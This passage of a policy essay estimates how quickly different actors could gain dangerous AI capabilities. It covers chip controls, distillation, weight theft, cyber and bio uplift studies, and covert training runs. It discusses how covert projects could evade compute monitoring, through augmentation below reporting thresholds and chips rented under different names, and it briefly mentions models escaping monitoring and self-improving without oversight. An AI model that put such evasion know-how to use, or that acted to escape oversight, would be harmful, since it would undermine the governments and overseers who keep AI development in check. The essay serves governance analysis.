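| DeepSeek, 2025–26 | Success with less of the input | About 4 months behind with R1, 8 with V4 | Chips, partly replaced by knowledge and staff | Chips and spending that DeepSeek didn't report; banned Nvidia chips. Benchmark tuning explains some of the better scores |
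| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Success with less of the input | About 4 to 6 months behind | The same | Nvidia chips used abroad, answers copied from Claude, benchmark tuning |
| xAI, 2024–25 | Time to success once the input arrived | Top score within about half a year, matched a week later | Chips at first, then methods or staff | Strong researchers already in place; compute used to hide weaker methods |
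| Meta, 2025–26 | Failure with plenty of the input | 44 against 65 on one index | Organisation and tacit knowledge | Chips used for other products; a focus on cheap models; too little time since the hiring |
| Chinese companies, late 2026 | Input taken away | Z.ai late, Moonshot expecting its release interval to double | Overseas chips | Tighter blocking of distillation; forecasts from unnamed sources |

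In the table, more chips helped every company that could use them well, but Meta could not turn its chips into a leading model. Companies with fewer chips stayed within a year of the frontier, though none of the Chinese ones passed it. Chips therefore look like the limiting input for the best Chinese companies, but not for Meta. Five cases are too few to show how large either effect is, and three of them come from one country under one set of rules.

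The cases also aren't a fair sample. DeepSeek and Moonshot are famous because they succeeded, while Chinese companies that tried with few chips and gave up attract much less attention. 01.AI, founded by the former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee, had stopped training the largest models by early 2025. A proper count would include every company like it, as the PNNL study included the states that never produced enriched uranium. The successes of DeepSeek and Moonshot are also weaker evidence than two independent cases would be, because Moonshot could read DeepSeek's paper on R1 and both companies may have learned from Claude. The missing months may not come from one input either, since a company with fewer chips also runs fewer experiments, which slows its researchers' learning.

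All the measurements also leave out the American companies' unreleased models. If the gap between those models and the public ones is growing, the true lag of Chinese companies is longer than the measured lag. A Chinese company might also keep its best model private, but that seems less likely for companies that depend on publishing weights to win customers.

The next year should provide better evidence, because Moonshot releases models regularly enough for a delay to be noticeable. K3 came out in July 2026, so K4 would be due in January 2027 on a six-month schedule or in July on a yearly one. A January release would reveal little about the controls, because Moonshot could have trained K4 before the deadline for existing data centres passes in February. The model after that would be a much better test. If it appears within six months of K4 and trails the frontier by no more than K3 did, then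 either the controls failed to remove the chips or Moonshot needed them less than it feared. Distinguishing between those explanations would require a count of the chips that Chinese companies use abroad, which at present only the data centres that rent them out could provide.

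## How the limiting input differs by actor and by danger

DeepSeek, Moonshot, xAI and Meta all set out to build their own leading models. An actor that only wants to use a dangerous capability can also wait for someone to publish a comparable model, steal one, or pay for access. Nuclear analysts estimate latency by working out how long each possible path to a weapon would take and finding the quickest. The same method works for AI, although the numbers are much rougher.

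### An estimate by route

Each route needs several inputs. The actor can usually gather them at the same time, so this stage takes as long as the slowest input. Some work, such as the training run, can start only when everything is ready. An actor's latency is therefore

latency = the smallest, over all routes, of [max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …) + *w*]

where each *t* is the time to obtain one input and *w* is the time for the work that follows.

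Suppose a company develops a dangerous capability in month 0, in a model that took 10^26 operations to train, and sells access from month 3. The compute needed for the capability falls by a factor of six each year, and the waiting-time formula converts each developer's compute shortfall into months. A developer that trains on the model's answers needs a quarter of the compute, but can't collect enough answers before month 4. Every developer then needs three months for training and testing. These numbers are all assumptions that a reader can change.

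| Input | Leading laboratory that wasn't first | Trailing laboratory with chips | State barred from chips | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run it can afford, in operations | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| Wait for enough compute, training alone | 0 | 0 | 15 months | 31 months |
| Wait for enough compute, using a rival's answers | 0 | 0 | 6 months | 22 months |
| Time to learn the methods | 4 months | 6 months | 4 months | 6 months |
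| Time to build a team that works well | 0 | 12 months | 0 | 12 months |

The estimate of four months to learn the methods is close to the time DeepSeek took to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. Twelve months to build a team is optimistic compared with Meta's recent experience. The state still has some chips because export bans don't stop all shipments.

The same figures give the date of the open release. Chinese companies short of chips publish the strongest open models, so the state's column applies to them too. They finish in month 9, six months after the original went on sale, a gap close to the lag on hacking tests. Everyone else then needs a month to get the published model running.

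| Route | Leading laboratory | Trailing laboratory | Barred state | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train alone | 7 months | 15 months | 18 months | 34 months |
| Train on a rival's answers | 7 months | 15 months | 9 months | 25 months |
| Use an open release | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| Steal the weights on release day | Not attempted | Not attempted | 4 months | Too difficult |
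| **Quickest route without theft** | **7 months** | **10 months** | **9 months** | **10 months** |

Buying access would give all four the capability in month 3, but only if the provider's safeguards failed.

The test from the bakery example shows which input limits each actor. The leading laboratory gains a month if it learns the methods a month sooner, so knowledge is its limiting input. The state gains nearly three weeks from 10 per cent more chips, so compute is its limiting input. If the state can steal the weights, the owner's security matters more than the state's own chips.

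The trailing laboratory and the small group would gain nothing from a little more of any input of their own, because both are waiting for somebody else to publish. More compute for the publisher would help them most. Chip controls on Chinese companies therefore delay criminals everywhere, though governments usually impose them for other reasons. Halving those companies' compute would delay their release by almost five months. The small group would wait only about three months longer, because it could instead download the best American open-weight model, which is roughly three months behind the best Chinese one.

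If nobody published, the small group would need 25 months, and training compute would be its limiting input. The trailing laboratory would need 15 months, and its limiting input would be its team. Its team would also limit it in building the next model, even if others did publish.

### Cyberattack

An actor with a model that can hack needs little else to cause harm, so for this danger nearly all of the actor's latency lies in getting the model. Which model it needs depends on the task. In its June 2026 review of Claude Mythos Preview, Epoch AI distinguished finding software flaws from building exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws.

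For exploits, the model made a clear difference. Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lead for Mythos Preview has a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months and is based on about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of this skill. Epoch AI also reports that the model completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no other model had completed, in three of ten attempts. Britain's AI Security Institute ran that test, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

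The evidence on finding software flaws is harder to interpret. Twenty-one organisations that used Mythos Preview to check their software reported 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. But Anthropic was also giving partners up to $100 million in usage credits, so they gained better weights and more inference compute at the same time. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The security company AISLE says that even small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. On curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

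Epoch AI thinks the advantage of stronger models in finding flaws lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. That saves skilled staff time. If a weak model produces 100 reports, 20 of them real, and a person needs half a day to check each one, finding the 20 real flaws takes 50 days of work. A model that can build the exploit proves a flaw is real without that work. A state with a large hacking service can spare the 50 days, but a gang of three probably can't, so strong weights help the gang more.

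GLM-5.3 offered similar skills about five months later, a month sooner than the example assumes. Once such a model is public, the gang's main obstacle is how quickly defenders install patches.

### Biological misuse

A model can't do laboratory work by itself, so the user's practical skill may be the slower input for this danger. In an analogy with nuclear weapons, the model would correspond to the fissile material and the laboratory work to weaponization.

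Language models help novices solve biology problems on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The one benchmark without an improvement required long written answers about virology, and novices scored 0.53 with models and 0.58 without.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from a real laboratory. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that modelled the production of a virus. Half could use the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that block dangerous questions. Neither group was given a protocol or told which materials to use. One of the organisers, writing for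 METR (2026), recalls that OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without. People with models did reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often. Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have had no effect or more than doubled the chance of success. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

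In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give good reasons to doubt that hands-on skill was the limiting input and that better models won't help much. Working with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, they reread the participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the tasks, which began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer.

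| People with access to models | Number |
|---|---|
| Started in the trial | 77 |
| Asked for any materials | 60 |
| Counted as choosing correctly in the original analysis | 56 |
| Actually used a correct plan in their last attempt | 29 |
| Succeeded at the task | 12 |

Of the 56 people originally counted as having a sound plan, 12 succeeded, or 21 per cent. The new count puts only 29 people in that group, which raises the success rate to 41 per cent. Much of what looked like clumsiness was the result of wrong advice from the models, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If good advice had given all 60 people a correct plan and they had succeeded at that 41 per cent rate, about 25 would have finished. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned correctly were likely to be more careful in the laboratory too.

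Even with better advice, more than half of them would still fail at that task, and the full sequence included other tasks. So practical skill remains a barrier for novices, but a weaker one than the headline result implies. Eight weeks is also a short time, and a novice waiting ten months for an open model could practise in the meantime.

Jia, Bostock, Mak and their SecureBio colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so nobody should treat inexperience as a security measure. This is persuasive about people with laboratory training, because they already have the input the novices lacked. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested such people, although they are the most likely to lack only the advice a model could give.

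Automation could also replace some of the skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with equipment failures, and its demonstrations involved no cells or animals. Turner concludes that AutoDNA doesn't show that novices could do dangerous work. It does show how actors could rent practical skill, as they already rent chips. The owner of such a laboratory could check its customers, as a company that rents out chips could.

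### Automated AI research

Cyberattacks and biological misuse become possible at a roughly fixed level of ability, while automated AI research is dangerous mainly because of its speed. Kaplan wants companies to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build their own successors faster than people can check them. The speed of this process would depend on how many agents and experiments an actor can run.

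The small group in the example gets the weights of a capable research model in month 10, but it gains little dangerous capability because it has so little compute. Anthropic probably spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, which would rent over two million H100 chips for the quarter at $2 a chip-hour. A group with 1,000 chips has about one two-thousandth of that. If agents do all the research and progress is proportional to compute, the group needs five and a half years to do what the company does in a day. Progress may rise more slowly than compute, because large numbers of agents duplicate some of one another's work. But even if it rises only with the square root of compute, the group still needs about six weeks to match one day of the company's research.

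A state barred from chips is in a less extreme position. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it would take three to ten times as long to do the same research. Stealing the weights would give it the leader's agents in month 4, but it would still progress more slowly than the leader, so compute is its limiting input here even if theft is easy.

A state can lose control of its own programme without winning the race, which is an argument against relying on limits to compute. If agents can keep improving algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, a smaller stock may delay a runaway without preventing it. If Davidson is right that scale-dependent methods would barely slow such a process, a cap on chips gives less protection than it seems to. The size of the leader's advantage would then matter less than the level of compute at which agents can sustain their own progress, which nobody has measured.

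The limiting inputs for the four actors therefore vary considerably by danger. The table assumes that open-weight models keep appearing and that safeguards on hosted models mostly hold.

| Actor | Cyberattack | Biological misuse | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | Knowledge of methods | Knowledge of methods, then access to a laboratory | Compute for experiments |
| Trailing laboratory with chips | A published or copied model | The same as for a leading laboratory | Staff and organisation |
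| State barred from chips | Compute, or weights if it can steal them | Probably no AI input, if it has biologists | Compute |
| Small group | Somebody else's weights, then unrepaired targets | Laboratory skill for novices, good advice for trained people | Compute, by a very wide margin |

### Open and secret programmes

Nuclear analysts also ask how a state would try to get a weapon. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, use three strategies from the political scientist Vipin Narang. A state that hedges builds up civilian technology and puts off deciding whether to make a weapon. A state that hides pursues one in secret, and a state that sprints openly pursues one as fast as it can.

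| Strategy | AI version | What outsiders could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Build large clusters and hire researchers for commercial work | Nearly everything except the intention |
| Hiding | Train a dangerous model at an undeclared site | Chip purchases, electricity use, researchers who stop publishing |
| Sprinting | Turn known clusters over to one project | Customers losing service, a sudden halt to other work |

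Hedging is easier in AI than in nuclear technology because ordinary commercial development already produces most of the dangerous capability. For example, a company that trains its model to find software flaws for customers has done most of the work an attacker needs. Also, no treaty or inspectorate has defined where civilian AI work ends.

How easily an actor can hide a weapons program depends on which steps outsiders can see. Allison and Herzog explain that enrichment and reprocessing need large plants or give off detectable emissions, while weaponization can take place in small laboratories. Inspectors therefore concentrate on fissile material. Large training runs have played the same role in AI, but smaller steps, such as further training of an existing model, are as hard to see as weaponization.

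Allison and Herzog model the contest as the ability to conceal minus the ability to detect. They start concealment at 20 and detection at 50, so detectors are ahead by 30. Concealment then rises smoothly, driven by commercial technology, while detection rises in occasional jumps after scandals, such as the 1991 discovery of Iraq's secret programme, which led to wider powers for inspectors. The starting values are invented, and the model is meant to organise the argument, not to forecast. But the contrast between steady and sudden improvement fits AI well, because algorithms improve every month while legislators revise a compute threshold every few years at best.

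A secret AI project can also wait without leaving a trace. A state that enriches natural uranium has to keep its plant running, for a year in the earlier breakout example. A small AI project that lacks compute can leave its chips switched off, or put off buying them, while other people's research reduces the amount it needs. It then needs the chips for only three months. If intelligence agencies had a 5 per cent chance each month of noticing an active secret site, they would catch the enrichment plant 46 per cent of the time and the training run 14 per cent of the time. The 5 per cent is a guess, and buying chips may be riskier than using them, but the training run itself can be detected for a much shorter period than enrichment can.

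As long as strong open-weight models are available, most actors have little reason to hide a training run, because they can download a model and do the remaining work on a modest number of chips. Secret training becomes attractive mainly if governments agree to stop open releases and limit large runs, so the agreement itself would lead some actors to hide the runs that its inspectors had to find.

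### Smaller models and the argument over covert projects

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) anticipated much of this problem. It calls the existing approach "Big Compute" because that approach assumes dangerous models come from a few large clusters that governments can watch. It lists five developments that weaken the assumption: small models, hidden models, augmented models, decentralised training and open weights.

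Kembery describes three ways a model can be hidden. It may fall legitimately below a reporting threshold, exceed the threshold without its developer reporting it, or sit in another country and reach users through the internet. He also cites an estimate that augmentation, which means getting more from a finished model through better prompts or a little further training, can match the gain from 5 to 20 times more training compute at less than 1 per cent of the cost. That is a serious problem for inspectors, because a developer could keep the visible training run within the limit and add the dangerous capability afterwards on a few chips.

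Decentralised training was a much weaker threat when Kembery wrote. Akash, a marketplace for rented computing power, offered 85 Nvidia A100 chips when a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. Since an A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, those 85 chips would need nearly three years for a run of 10^24 operations, even if the slow links between them caused no delay. Small groups could use such a network to adapt an existing model, but not to train a strong one. A well-funded project would do better to rent from several ordinary data centres under different names.

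Proposals for international agreements mostly rest on Big Compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit training operations and verify the limits by tracking AI chips. It acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information but considers an unrestrained race worse. Plan A would publish algorithmic advances and monitor the clusters able to use them, so it also relies on chips.

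Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure about its training compute reopened the question. 2001zhaozhao, commenting on backslashN's post, thought that covert projects were easier than Plan A's designers had modelled, so a pause couldn't last as long. The commenter's reasons were that frontier models need less compute than people had believed and that better algorithms are easier to find, which matters more under a plan that makes everybody share them. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the same post, said that the answer depends on how much compute it takes for the more dangerous capabilities to appear. He guessed that this is still about 10^26 operations for a model like Claude Fable 5.

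Even if Nesov's guess is right, the agreements would not work for long. Completing 10^26 operations in a year takes about 7,900 chips. If inspectors could account for 99 per cent of the world's AI chips, the rest would be more than enough, since Epoch AI's figures on inference imply about 3.5 million Blackwell chips worldwide, and 1 per cent of those is 35,000. But many small owners would hold the unaccounted chips, and a covert project would have to collect them without drawing attention.

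The best defence of Plan A is that a covert project with so few chips couldn't keep up with the monitored ones. This argument holds for automated AI research, where speed matters, but not for biological misuse or a fixed set of hacking skills.

Anthropic has responded by asking for rules based on more than compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a threshold of 10^26 operations alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. He expects the proposed threshold of 10^25 to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks its training is more efficient. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that the company wants limits to reflect models' final abilities, their capacity to escape monitoring and the share of AI research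 they do. It also wants outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories.

These would be better rules for companies that cooperate, but they wouldn't help find a covert project, because evaluators can't test a model they don't know about. To find one, governments would still have to trace chips, and perhaps people and money. Allison and Herzog mention that intelligence agencies already search trade, shipping and financial records for illicit nuclear purchases. Similar searches for AI chips would work best while a dangerous model still needs thousands of them.

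### Doubling or halving the efficiency rate

The sixfold yearly fall in the compute requirement is the least certain number in these estimates. The table shows the results with that number halved and doubled, and everything else unchanged.

| Result | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Twelvefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory's latency | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Barred state's latency, without theft | 13 months | 9 months | 7 months |
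| Trailing laboratory's or small group's latency, with open releases | 14 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| Small group's latency, without open releases | 38 months | 25 months | 19 months |
| Chips needed to match the original run in a year, three years later | 290 | 37 | 5 |

The leading laboratory's result doesn't change, because it was never short of compute. The largest change is in the small group's latency when nobody publishes a model, which moves by 13 months in one direction and 6 in the other. A wait depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain, so even a large error in that gain changes the wait fairly modestly.

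The number of chips that inspectors would have to find changes far more. After *t* years, it has fallen by a factor of the yearly gain raised to the power *t*, so doubling the yearly gain makes the number eight times smaller after three years than it would otherwise be. The smallest figure in the table is probably unrealistic, since five chips may not be able to train a model that holds enough knowledge. Even at the slow rate, the 290 chips would fit in a small server room.

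An agreement could slow this fall by restricting the publication of new methods. A covert project would then have to do its own research, which would keep its chips and staff busy for longer and give intelligence agencies more chances to notice it. Plan A's openness makes the declared laboratories easier to check, but it also spares covert projects some of that research. Its designers would have to decide how much openness to keep, since more of it would bring forward the date at which a few hundred hidden chips are enough.
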